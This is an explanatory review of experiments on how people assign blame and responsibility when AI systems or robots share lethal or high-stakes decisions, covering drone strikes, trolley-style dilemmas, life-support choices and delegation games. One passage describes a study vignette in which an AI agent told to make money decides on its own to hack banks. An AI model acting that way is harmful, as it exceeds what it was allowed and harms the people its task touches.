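# Experimental evidence on how people assign blame when AI shares lethal or high-stakes decisions

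## What do these experiments measure when they ask who is to blame?

Research on blame and artificial intelligence (AI) studies how people judge those involved when a machine contributes to a decision that kills or seriously harms someone. The machine may be a weapon that picks its own targets, a program that recommends a treatment, a self-driving car or a risk score given to a judge. In most of the experiments, participants read a short story and then rate how much blame, or something close to blame, each character deserves. The practical question is whether people judge a commander, a doctor or a company less harshly because a machine contributed to the decision.

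*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes the evidence on who gets more blame as mixed and dependent on context. The results may conflict partly because the earlier studies it surveys measured different judgements. Some measured blame, and others measured responsibility or accountability.

### Five judgements about one death

Suppose an officer sees a lorry full of explosives heading for a crowded market and orders an armed drone to destroy it, knowing that the blast may kill a farmer beside the road. The drone's software tracks the lorry and releases the missile. The market is safe, but the farmer dies. The technician who loaded the drone had been ordered to fit a smaller warhead, which would have spared the farmer, but did not bother. The technician then dies of an illness before any trial, and the defence ministry pays the farmer's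 family, as the law requires whether or not anyone was at fault.

Causal responsibility is the degree to which observers see an agent as having brought about an outcome, whether or not the agent is at fault, and the software has plenty of it. Moral responsibility is the degree to which they see an agent as properly answerable for the outcome. The officer, who knowingly chose the strike, clearly owes the family an explanation. Blame is a judgement that an agent deserves moral criticism. Many observers would hardly blame the officer, who had a good reason, and most of the blame here belongs to the technician. Punishment is a burden that others impose for wrongdoing, and here nobody is punished. Legal liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it falls on a ministry that may have done nothing wrong.

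Legal responsibility and blame can also differ when no AI is involved. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, gives the case of a food-plant manager whom the law holds responsible for tainted meat although the manager followed every safety precaution. With AI, people may instead blame something that the law cannot hold liable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, trained American participants in the legal idea of fault and had them act as jurors in cases about accidents involving generative AI, such as the loss of a company's data. Of the 190 participants in the relevant analysis, 69 assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one story, though under current American law it cannot be a defendant or compensate anyone.

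"Responsibility" is the most ambiguous word on the questionnaires. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) leave it out of their model in *A Theory of Blame* because researchers have used it to mean causing an event, foreseeing it, intending it, having a duty to prevent it and deserving blame for it. They also report that responsibility ratings are less sensitive than blame ratings to changes in intention, foreseeability and justification. The officer in the example would score high on responsibility with or without a good reason for the strike. A study that measures only responsibility could therefore miss a fall in blame that comes from a good excuse. Lewry and Lombrozo (2026) also point out, in work on inequality, that a judgement of responsibility may be backward-looking, about what led to a harm, or forward-looking, about who should put it right.

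Anger and judgments of wrongness also differ from blame. People can be angry at the weather, and they can think an act wrong without blaming the person who did it. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) lists anger, outrage, responsibility, blame, punishment and dismissal from a job among people's reactions to a harmful mistake by another human, and concludes that people seem to have the same range of reactions to machines.

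### Two accounts of how people arrive at blame

Malle and colleagues call their account the path model because the observer's reasoning branches. The observer first notices an event that breaks a norm, then asks whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, the observer may feel sad or worried but has nobody to blame. If an agent did, the observer asks whether the agent acted intentionally. For an intentional act, blame depends on the agent's reasons, ranging from minimal if they were good to maximal if they were bad. For an unintentional act, the observer asks whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so, which includes being able to foresee it. If either is missing, the model predicts no blame.

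Malle and colleagues tested this order by letting participants ask questions about a bad event before judging it. People asked about causes first, then intention, then reasons. When the harm was unintentional, they often asked whether anyone could have prevented it, though they also asked for background. In a second test, participants could accept or refuse pieces of information, and the same order appeared even when they had only two seconds to respond.

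The jury study by Nguyen and colleagues offers a rougher check from an AI setting. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about each human or corporate party's causal role, duty and capacity, and then divided up the fault. Their answers predicted fairly well which party would get more blame, but predicted poorly how much each would get. When a participant's answers placed one party further along the path to blame, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. The model was much worse at predicting equal shares. Parties with identical answers received shares within ten points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% after shuffling.

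Alicke starts with control, which an observer judges by three links: from mind to behaviour (did the person freely choose to act?), from behaviour to consequence (how much did the act contribute?) and from mind to consequence (did the person want and foresee this result?). Weakness in any link can reduce blame. So far this resembles the path model, but Alicke adds that observers react emotionally to the people and the harm while they are still weighing the evidence. A bad first reaction leads to what he calls blame validation, in which observers exaggerate the person's control, lower the standard of proof or look for facts that support the blame they already want to give.

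In an earlier experiment, reported in *Culpable Causation*, Alicke (1992) told participants about a driver who was speeding home and had an accident with several contributing causes. Participants named the driver as the primary cause more often when he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, even though his motive did not affect how the crash happened.

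Malle and colleagues hold that people reach blame through an orderly, if fallible, search for information, while Alicke holds that a wish to blame biases that search. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the path model, argues that blame and the search may influence each other repeatedly as people imagine how things might have gone otherwise. If participants in the AI studies who see an operator as having little control also blame the operator less, the correlation fits either Malle's or Alicke's account. Participants may have excused the operator because they saw little control, or they may have rated the control lower because they already felt lenient.

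Social pressure also pushes people to base blame on evidence, since those who accuse others usually have to give grounds. According to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the path model, standards of evidence decline when the critic is anonymous or the exchange takes place online. Many participants in vignette studies answer anonymously online and never have to defend their ratings, so they may require less evidence to assign blame than a colleague or an inquiry would.

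### Where a machine enters the judgement

How a machine affects these steps depends on its job. An adviser recommends an action, which a human then accepts or rejects. A supervised system carries out the action itself while a human keeps some control over it. An autonomous executor chooses and carries out the harmful action on its own. Engineers and lawyers describe the human as in, on or out of "the loop". A human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop can step in to stop it, and a human out of the loop has no role once the system is running.

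These are points on a scale. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, borrows a measure of how much a device can do without human input. On this measure, a remotely piloted drone has no autonomy, a landmine has very little and a self-driving car has a good deal. A machine can also influence the outcome when a human has the final say. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to sort aircraft into friend and foe. The pilot fires based on a decision the software has already made.

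The two psychological accounts suggest several points where the machine could change how much people blame the human. The table lists these predictions, which experiments may or may not support.

| Part of the judgement | How a machine could lower blame on the human | How it could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The machine's own choice comes between the human's act and the death | The human set the machine going, and nobody else could have |
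| Intention | The human never chose this victim | The human picked the machine knowing what it would do |
| Reasons | A system with a good record recommended the act | The human overruled advice that turned out to be right |
| Obligation to prevent | The task had passed to the machine | Watching the machine was the human's job |
| Capacity to prevent | The machine acted too fast or too unpredictably | A warning or a stop button gave the human a chance |
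| First emotional reaction | Anger settles on the machine | Leaving a life-or-death choice to a machine looks callous |

Neither account yields a single prediction for "AI involvement", because the same machine can both raise and lower the blame a person receives. An operator with a stop button but only half a second to press it has a clear duty to prevent harm and almost no capacity to do so. The research that Malle and colleagues review suggests that rank matters here, because people in higher positions have stronger obligations to prevent harm and receive more blame when it happens.

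Observers may also blame the machine itself. Much of the research explains this through mind perception, the degree to which people see a machine as able to think, intend or feel. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found across three studies that people who perceive more of a mind in an AI are more likely to blame it. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link, with correlations of 0.12 for perceived planning and self-control and 0.11 for perceived feeling. However, they asked about the AI systems that participants use every day, and a person may see less of a mind in a chatbot than in the machine in the story. Blaming the machine does not by itself reduce blame on the human, since observers can blame both.

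### How a vignette experiment works

In a vignette experiment, the researcher writes two or more versions of a story that differ in one or a few controlled details. In the drone story, for example, a human pilot might decide to fire in one version and software in the other. The researcher assigns the versions to participants at random, which spreads stern and lenient people roughly evenly across the groups. If the groups' average ratings then differ by too much to be due to chance, the difference must come from what changed in the story.

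The comparison case is the version of the scenario against which a study measures a rise or fall in blame. A blame shift occurs when a machine's involvement lowers the blame given to a human, relative to that case. The choice of comparison case can determine whether blame appears to rise or fall. For example, an officer who sends out an autonomous drone might receive less blame than one who fires the missile in person, but more than one who sends a human pilot. Both findings would be true, but neither alone would establish that "AI reduces blame".

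Participants usually answer on a numbered scale, for example from 1 (no blame) to 7 (complete blame). Many studies have them rate each agent separately, so an officer and the software can both get a 7 or both get a 1. Others use a single slider with an agent at each end, or ask for percentages that add up to 100. The wording and order of the questions also matter. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) turned a philosopher's story about surrendering soldiers into an experiment. They asked about causal responsibility just before moral responsibility so that participants would keep the two apart.

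When shares of fault must add up to 100%, removing one party's share means increasing someone else's. Nguyen and colleagues had mock jurors divide the fault again after telling them that the AI could bear no legal fault. Three participants had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the system, 35% to its user and 15% to the AI. One of them moved the AI's whole 15% to the company, while another raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%, and cut the company to 30%. The AI's share "leaked" to victims and users in 71 of 97 cases if the company should have absorbed all of it, but in 26 of 95 if every remaining party's share should have grown in proportion.

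To compare effects across different scales, researchers often report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread:

*d* = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation

In an invented example, the officer's average blame is 5.0 with a human pilot and 4.2 with software, and the standard deviation is 1.6, so *d* is 0.8 ÷ 1.6, or 0.5. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a medium effect, the groups overlap heavily. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about three in ten people in the software group would blame the officer more than the average person in the human-pilot group does.

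An interaction effect occurs when the size or direction of one difference depends on something else. Suppose software lowers the officer's blame by 0.8 points in the war story but raises a surgeon's blame by 0.2 points in a hospital story. The interaction is the difference between those two changes, or 1 point. An average over both stories would show a drop of 0.3 points and hide the increase in the surgeon's blame.

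### The responsibility gap and the retribution gap

Several of these experiments take their question from a philosophical argument first made by Matthias in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We hold people responsible only if they have control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely what to do. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator is then responsible for normal use, and the maker remains responsible for defects. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from experience which ground is safe and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command this, and the programmer wrote a sound program that has since added to its own data. The result is a responsibility gap, a case in which an autonomous system does harm and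 nobody can justly be held responsible.

Sparrow applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks who could be put on trial. The programmers may have warned of the risk, and they could neither control nor predict what the system would come to choose. The commander gave an order, but the order did not determine the target. Sparrow rejects the comparison with artillery, whose users accept that some shells will stray, because this weapon selects its own targets. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a principle of just war requires that someone be able to answer for each death, but the machine cannot be morally responsible and in some cases no human can justly be held responsible either.

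Critics dispute the second premise. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can determine who is responsible for the weapon. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person could accept responsibility in advance as a condition of holding a prestigious office. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap need not be a problem.

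No survey can settle this dispute, because it is about what is just. If participants blame the commander, Sparrow can reply that they are being unfair. But he also makes one psychological claim in passing, that we typically "baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine, and experiments can test that.

Danaher builds far more psychology into his argument. A retribution gap is a mismatch between people's wish to punish someone for a harm and the absence of anyone who deserves it. His reasoning has six steps:

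1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people look to attach retributive blame to that agent or to someone who answers for it, and many philosophers think they are right to. The first half is a psychological claim that experiments can test.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more of these outcomes. This is a forecast about technology.
3. People will therefore look to blame robots, or their makers and programmers. This is psychological again, and vignette experiments test it most directly.
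4. Neither the robots nor the makers and programmers will deserve that blame. This is a moral claim, and ratings cannot confirm it.
5. If people look for a deserving target and there is none, a retribution gap exists. This is true by definition.
6. The spread of robots will therefore open such a gap. The conclusion needs both the psychology and the morality to be right.

Danaher supports the first step with evidence that people readily see agency behind events, punish norm-breakers even when this leaves them worse off, and fit the punishment to what the offender deserves. He thinks compensating the victims of robots is the easier problem. Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, or a public insurance fund could do this, but neither would identify a culprit.

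Kneer and Christen point out that, if the psychological steps hold, people can misplace blame in two ways. People may condemn a programmer or commander who took every reasonable precaution, or they may blame the machine and excuse a human who deserved blame. Only the second would be a blame shift, and to detect it a study has to measure blame on both the human and the machine.

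## Is a machine blamed differently from a human for the same life-or-death decision?

The simplest test keeps a story fixed and changes only whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The differences in blame are usually small and often depend on which option the agent chose. These experiments measure how readily people blame a machine that replaces a human. Because they don't compare the same human with and without a machine's help, they cannot show whether that help shifts blame.

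### A strike that may kill a child

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2017) compared judgments of humans and machines facing the same military dilemma, in three survey studies with 720, 549 and 556 participants. A missile strike on a terrorist compound would risk a child's life, while cancelling the strike would protect the child but risk a terrorist attack. The agent who had to choose was a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI. Participants said what the agent should do and rated how much blame it deserved for what it did.

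Participants who were willing to judge the machines held all three agents to the same standard, and more than 80% said the agent should launch. But they blamed the human pilot more than the machines for cancelling the strike and less than the machines for launching it. This interaction was small (*d* of about 0.2 to 0.3).

Malle and colleagues attribute the pattern to the chain of command. People see a pilot as part of an organisation with superiors and orders, so a pilot who launches can cite it as justification, while a pilot who cancels has gone against it. People less readily see a machine as part of such a structure, so they excuse it less for launching and blame it less for cancelling. Participants also explained and justified the decisions differently for humans and machines. The ratings cover only the pilot or the machine, not how much blame the commanders should bear.

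If this is right, the extra blame for cancelling should shrink when commanders leave the choice to the pilot, because the pilot then disobeys no one. The third study supports this account only tentatively, and the authors write that the differences "seem to stem from" people's assumptions about social structures. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, a later book chapter by Malle and Scheutz (2021), gives a broader explanation: people can find a justification for a human's decision by imagining what it was like to make it, but they cannot do this for a machine. This explanation covers cases without commanders, but it is harder to refute because an observer can imagine some justification for almost anything a person does.

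### Participants who refuse to judge a machine

Many participants did not accept that a machine could be a moral agent. Only 72% of those who read about the AI were comfortable making moral judgements about it, and only 51% of those who read about the autonomous drone. The blame comparison leaves out the participants who were not comfortable doing so.

The name given to the machine probably explains some of the gap between the two figures, since the dilemma was the same. In *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023), participants read about accidents in factories, hospitals and other settings. They blamed an "autonomous robot" 0.29 points more, on a seven-point scale, than a "machine" that had caused the same injury.

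Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) explain the exclusions in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*. Blaming an agent for a deliberate choice presupposes that it can weigh conflicting reasons and choose for itself. Some participants deny that robots can do this. In explaining their ratings, they write that a robot has no moral compass, lacks conscious thought, or merely follows programs written by humans, who are the proper targets of blame. The researchers find these comments with a keyword search and then check them by hand. On this reasoning, a rating of zero from such a participant means that they think the question makes no sense, not that the machine decided well.

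That is a fair reason to analyse these people separately, but leaving them out creates two problems. The first is that it can bias the comparison between the machines and the human pilot. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but the exclusions then remove people only from the machine groups. Everyone who read about the pilot stays in, including those who would have refused to judge a drone. If people who are willing to blame a machine are also harsher in general, the results will overstate how much blame machines receive relative to the pilot. Comparing a machine that launches with one that cancels is safer because the exclusions affect both groups, unless the decision itself changes how many people refuse.

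The second problem is that the result no longer describes the whole public. Suppose, as an invented example, that willing participants give each machine 40 points out of 100 for launching, while the pilot gets 32. If everyone who refused counted as a zero, the AI's average would fall to 0.72 × 40, or about 29, and the drone's to 0.51 × 40, or about 20. Both machines would then receive less blame than the pilot, reversing the finding. The pilot already receives more blame for cancelling, so the zeros would widen that gap. The claim that people blame a human more for cancelling is therefore more likely to hold for the whole public than the claim that they blame a machine more for launching.

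The participants excluded from the main analysis also matter because some of them wanted to blame the machine's programmers. Anyone who hopes to avoid blame by shifting it to a machine would have to persuade these people too.

### The runaway mine train

Before the drone story, *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) adapted philosophy's trolley dilemma to a coal mine. A repairman or a repair robot sees a train without brakes carrying four miners towards a wall. Switching the train to a side track would save the four but kill one miner working there. The two online experiments had 316 participants in total.

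People thought it worse for the human to act than to do nothing, but not for the robot. In the second experiment, 49% thought the human wrong to switch the train and 15% thought the human wrong not to. For the robot, the figures were 13% and 30%. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) reported three further studies that found more evidence of this asymmetry, chiefly for robots that looked mechanical.

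Komatsu and colleagues then ran an experiment in Japan, giving a Japanese translation of the story to 503 participants. Their second experiment, run in both countries, used a new version in which the agent could stop the train by opening a chute, but one miner would fall through it to his death. The table gives the average blame in each study on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Study | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
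|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, US | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan | 38 | 22 | 36 | 30 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan and US | 41 | 14 | 42 | 24 |

In all three rows, people blame the robot more than the human for doing nothing, by 17, 8 and 9 points. In the first study, they also blame the human 20 points more than the robot for acting, but this gap nearly disappears in the later two. Together, the studies support only the narrower claim that people blame a robot more than a human for letting the four miners die.

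Even this difference is modest. Komatsu and colleagues cite an average interaction of *d* = 0.25 across a series of studies with more than 3,000 Americans. In their own second experiment, the difference in blame for doing nothing was *d* = 0.42 among Japanese participants and 0.24 among Americans, and the American result was not significant by itself. The difference was larger among people who had said the agent was permitted to act and then learned that it had not acted; they blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human.

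In the second experiment, 19% of Japanese participants who read about the robot refused to treat it as a moral agent, compared with 25% of the Americans. The asymmetry was at least as strong in Japan, where the researchers excluded a smaller share of people, so the exclusions alone probably did not create it.

Small changes to the story can remove the asymmetry, though. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, an undated draft that shares its title with the 2021 chapter, Scheutz and Malle rewrote the mine story so that hitting the single miner slows the train, which made the miner's death the means of saving the others. The 199 participants gave an average of 42 points of blame for switching the train and 22 for leaving it, with no reliable difference between human and robot. The new text also put more stress on saving lives, so Scheutz and Malle could not be sure which change was responsible.

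Other researchers have had mixed results. Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, put the original questions to 200 people and found a slight difference in the same direction, but it was not significant. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, ran three experiments with 626 participants. In their trolley story, students gave an AI program 44 points of blame and a railway worker 32, and blame did not reliably depend on whether the agent had acted. In their footbridge story, where the agent can save five people only by pushing someone in front of the trolley, students blamed the agent more for pushing than for doing nothing, whether it was a human or an AI. This agrees with the draft by Scheutz and Malle, in which the victim's body also stops or slows the vehicle. Perhaps using a person in this way looks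 so bad that it hardly matters who does it.

The drone study and a rescue study both count against a popular explanation of the early results, which is that people want machines to be utilitarian, meaning willing to sacrifice one person to save several. In the mine dilemma, a robot that refuses to sacrifice one person receives more blame than a human who refuses, but in the drone study, a machine that refuses to risk the child's life receives less blame than the pilot. In the rescue study, *Innocence over utilitarianism*, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) found that people judged a robot more favourably when it saved one innocent accident victim than when it saved the two people who had caused the accident.

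The explanation from justifications fits both the mine and the strike. Observers can understand a repairman who cannot bring himself to kill and a pilot who follows the mission, but they do not extend the same understanding to a machine. However, Malle and Scheutz proposed the general version of this explanation after the results were known, so those results are weak evidence for it.

The difference may disappear in stories that are not dilemmas. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham gave participants stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which an agent followed or broke a norm. Breaking the norm increased blame by a similar amount for humans and machines. People find justifications for humans in a dilemma, but they may find few when an agent has plainly done wrong.

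### What the agent knew and how things turned out

The path model of blame puts great weight on what an agent knew and wanted. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people attribute guilty mental states to machines. Their 513 participants read about a human, a group such as a company, or an AI-driven robot that knowingly risked polluting groundwater. The pollution did serious harm in one version, and nothing happened in the other.

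Ratings of blame were broadly similar for all three agents, and so were ratings of recklessness and of the desire to do harm. Participants could also say that the robot "knew" of the risk only in a figurative sense, but they were generally unwilling to do so. Their willingness to blame a machine thus went with a willingness to see in it the knowledge that makes a person culpable. (How far this perception of a mind explains blame is a larger question, which also affects companies.)

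Unexpectedly, people were less willing to blame the robot when the harm occurred than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may sense a danger in blaming robots once someone has been hurt, because the humans responsible could then escape blame. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, and it would be risky to draw strong conclusions from a single surprising result.

It is also hard to reconcile with the main conclusion of Hidalgo and colleagues, that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They compared how 5,904 Americans reacted to humans and machines in dozens of scenarios. In one, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people, and a politician or an algorithm can either save half of the town for certain or try to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. When the gamble failed and many people died, participants thought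 that the politician had acted more morally than the algorithm, and they rated the algorithm's action as more harmful. They also preferred the politician when the gamble succeeded. When the agent took the safe option, they judged the two about equally on harm and morality.

Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that a politician who tries to save everyone and fails gets credit for trying to do the right thing, while an algorithm that fails looks defective. Participants saw the failed gamble as equally intentional in both cases, so perceived intent doesn't explain why they judged the algorithm more harshly.

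The two studies measured different things, which may explain part of the conflict. Stuart and Kneer asked about blame and told participants that the agent knew of the risk. In the tsunami scenario, participants rated harm, morality and how much they liked the agent. Someone can think an algorithm did badly and want to replace it without thinking it deserves blame.

### A doctor who turns off life support

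The same caution applies to *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025), which reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. The experiments measured approval of a decision rather than blame, with statements such as that the doctor who carried it out "did what was right".

In the basic story, set in 2051, Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident, and a human doctor or an AI concludes that he will probably never wake up. Participants approved more of turning off the ventilator when a human doctor decided than when a robot doctor did. The difference on a seven-point scale was 0.76 points among 628 English speakers and 0.52 points among 301 Czech speakers. When the doctor kept Andy alive, approval did not differ reliably between the human and the robot.

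Later experiments split the work between one agent who recommended turning off life support and another who made the final decision. Finnish and English-speaking participants approved most when both agents were human. Approval was lower when an AI made the recommendation, even if a human doctor reviewed it and made the final decision. The next experiment, with 1,154 participants, tested all four pairings of humans and machines. Participants preferred a human in each role when the decision was to turn off life support, but showed no such preference for either role when the decision was to keep it on.

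Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people judge a machine that recommends and a machine that decides in much the same way. The experiments show that giving a human the last word is not enough to restore approval, but they do not establish that the two roles reduce approval equally. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, found that people were averse to machines making medical and military decisions, even when the results were good, and tested an advisory role as one way to make machines more acceptable. In the life-support case, however, a machine adviser still lowers approval. The approval ratings do not show whether it also changes how much people blame the doctor.

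The researchers then looked for conditions under which the preference for human doctors disappears. In one experiment the patient was conscious, terminally ill and asking to die. In the detailed results, participants still approved more of the human doctor when the patient received a medically assisted death, although according to the abstract the preference vanished for active euthanasia, such as a lethal injection. The difference was unreliable only when the doctor withdrew a respirator, where it was 0.29 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.70 that includes both no difference and one as large as the Czech result. The size of the preference also did not vary reliably across the experiment's four kinds of treatment, so it is hard to say that the patient's consciousness made it disappear.

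When the story described both doctors as precise and well regarded, participants approved about equally of a human and a robot who turned off life support. The robot's disadvantage shifted to the decision to keep the patient alive, where participants now preferred the human by 0.47 points. In a final experiment, all the doctors were AI systems. Approval was 0.21 points higher when the AI could explain its method, and a gain of about 12 percentage points in accuracy would have made up for a method it could not explain. Because this experiment included no human doctor, it cannot show that a lack of explanation causes the preference for humans.

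Laakasuo and colleagues registered their plans in advance, but none of their hypotheses held consistently, and they ask readers to treat the whole series as exploratory. They also criticise Stuart and Kneer's study for having no version in which the agent decides against the risky act. Without one, it is hard to tell whether people dislike the machine or its decision. Their own experiments include that version, but eight years after the drone study, they still write that no theory can predict which decisions people will judge differently when a machine makes them.

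## Is someone who delegates a harmful task to a machine blamed less than someone who delegates it to a person?

Unlike the mine and drone studies, experiments on delegation can keep the same superior in both versions of a story, so researchers can test whether using a machine reduces the blame that person receives. In the closest wartime test, participants held a general more responsible for sending an AI pilot than for sending a human one. In a laboratory game with real money, people treated delegators more leniently when a machine had failed than when the delegators had failed themselves, but the results do not establish that delegating to a machine reduces blame more than delegating to another person.

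### The general and the surrendering soldiers

Kneer and Christen based their story on Sparrow's example of an autonomous aircraft. General Smith sends a combat aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. In one version the pilot is Woods, an experienced human, and in the other it is EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

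Participants in the US, Japan and Germany each read one version and rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths. Kneer and Christen recruited 398 people and kept 307 after removing non-native speakers, people who failed an attention check and people who answered the first question within 15 seconds.

The table gives the differences between the two versions as Cohen's *d*. The combined figures for all three countries appear in Kneer and Christen's 2023 draft. For the pilot and the general, the published paper gives the same figures for each country as the draft.

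| Difference between the versions | US | Japan | Germany | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the bombing | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| AI pilot less responsible than human pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| General more responsible when he sends the AI | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Average responsibility of pilot and general | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

None of the differences in the top and bottom rows is statistically significant. Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether a human or a machine flew the aircraft, but they assigned less responsibility to the pilot and more to the general when the pilot was a machine.

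Participants still assigned some moral responsibility to the AI pilot. Its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the US and Germany, and did not differ reliably from the midpoint in Japan. This counts against Sparrow's remark that people baulk at the idea of a morally responsible machine. Ratings of causal and moral responsibility differed, so participants were probably not just reporting that the machine had caused the deaths.

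Participants in the US and Germany rated the general's responsibility clearly above the midpoint only when he had sent the AI. Japanese participants held him responsible whether he had sent the AI or a person. These ratings are substantial given that he ordered an attack on a factory and never told anyone to kill prisoners.

Kneer and Christen take the similar averages in the bottom row as support for Danaher's claim that people look for someone to hold responsible even when a machine did the harm. If ordinary people shared the philosophers' view that nobody is answerable in such cases, they would have rated the general and the AI near the bottom of the scale, and they did not. But the experiment could easily have missed a small difference between the versions. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval around 0.16 runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.4. It is therefore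 safer to say that total responsibility did not fall by much than that it stayed the same.

### Has the machine excused anyone?

In the abstract of their draft, Kneer and Christen write that people "partially exculpate" humans who work with autonomous systems. In the published paper, they make a similar claim about humans higher up the chain of command and cite the general's ratings, but those ratings went up when he sent the AI. "Partially exculpate" can only fit a comparison between the general who sends an AI and the human pilot who drops the bomb.

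Some invented ratings illustrate the pattern of the results. Suppose participants give the human pilot 6.0 and the general who sent him 4.0, but give the AI pilot 4.6 and the general who sent it 5.2.

- Compared with a general who sends a human, the general who sends an AI is 1.2 points worse off. The machine has made him more responsible.
- Compared with a human pilot who kills the prisoners himself, he is 0.8 points better off.
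- The average for the pair hardly changes, falling from 5.0 to 4.9.

Whether blame has shifted here depends entirely on which case the reader uses for comparison. For a general choosing between a human crew and an autonomous aircraft, the relevant comparison is with a general who sends a human, and by that comparison using the machine does not reduce the general's blame at all. A victims' lawyer looking for a human to put on trial might care more about the comparison with the human pilot. In the invented figures, the most responsible human scores 6.0 when a human flies and only 5.2 when the AI does. The AI's own score of 4.6 doesn't help the lawyer if the court cannot try a machine.

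Even so, "exculpate" is an odd word for the gap between the general and the human pilot. The general ordered a raid on a factory, while the pilot bombed men who had surrendered, so the general might be blamed less simply because he did less. To show that the machine excused him, the experiment would need another version in which the general flies the aircraft and drops the bomb himself.

Other research supports the idea that people put most of the blame on whoever carries out a harmful act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, one agent tells another to make money, and the second independently decides to hack banks. Participants put more blame on the agent that did the hacking, whether it was the human or the AI. When the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, the average blame was 94 for the human and 25 for the AI. On this pattern,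 people would blame a general who only gives orders less than a human pilot, whatever they think of machines.

The rise in the general's responsibility also has some support from Hidalgo and colleagues, who found that giving work to an AI tends to concentrate responsibility further up the chain of command. Kneer and Christen connect their result to the philosopher Sven Nyholm's proposal that people who use autonomous systems are in the position of supervisors and can be responsible for what those systems do. Sparrow compares holding the general responsible to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The experiment does not show whether participants rejected lack of control as an excuse or never thought of it, because they were not asked how much control the general had or what he should have expected.

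There are two further reasons for caution. Kneer and Christen measured moral responsibility, which is less sensitive than blame to a good excuse. They also always asked about the pilot before the general, so a participant who had just given a machine a low rating may have felt that someone still had to answer for the deaths. Kneer and Christen suggest showing the same people both versions, which tends to reduce bias in moral judgements. Someone who reads about both generals might decide that they deserve the same rating or that the difference is justified.

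### Leaving an unfair choice to another person

Economists have studied delegation using money instead of ratings. In their experiments, participants can harm one another on a small scale. The stakes are far lower than in the war story, but victims can punish the people they hold responsible by taking real money from them.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. One player, called the dictator, chose between two divisions. The fair one gave everybody 5 points. The unfair one gave 9 points each to the dictator and a second player, the potential delegate, and 1 point each to two receivers. The dictator could instead hand the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse.

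One randomly chosen receiver could then give up one point to take away up to seven from the other players, in any combination. After an unfair division, that was the receiver's only point. All the receivers decided in advance what they would do in each possible situation.

Receivers punished dictators much less for an unfair division when a delegate chose it. They took an average of 4.27 points from dictators who chose the unfair division themselves. When the dictator delegated and the delegate chose it, receivers took 1.31 points from the dictator and 3.96 from the delegate. A wish to even out incomes cannot explain who was punished, because the dictator and the delegate each earned 9 points whoever chose the unfair division.

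This made delegation the most profitable option for the dictator. About 40% of delegates chose the unfair division, so a dictator who delegated could expect, after punishment:

0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) ≈ 5.93 points

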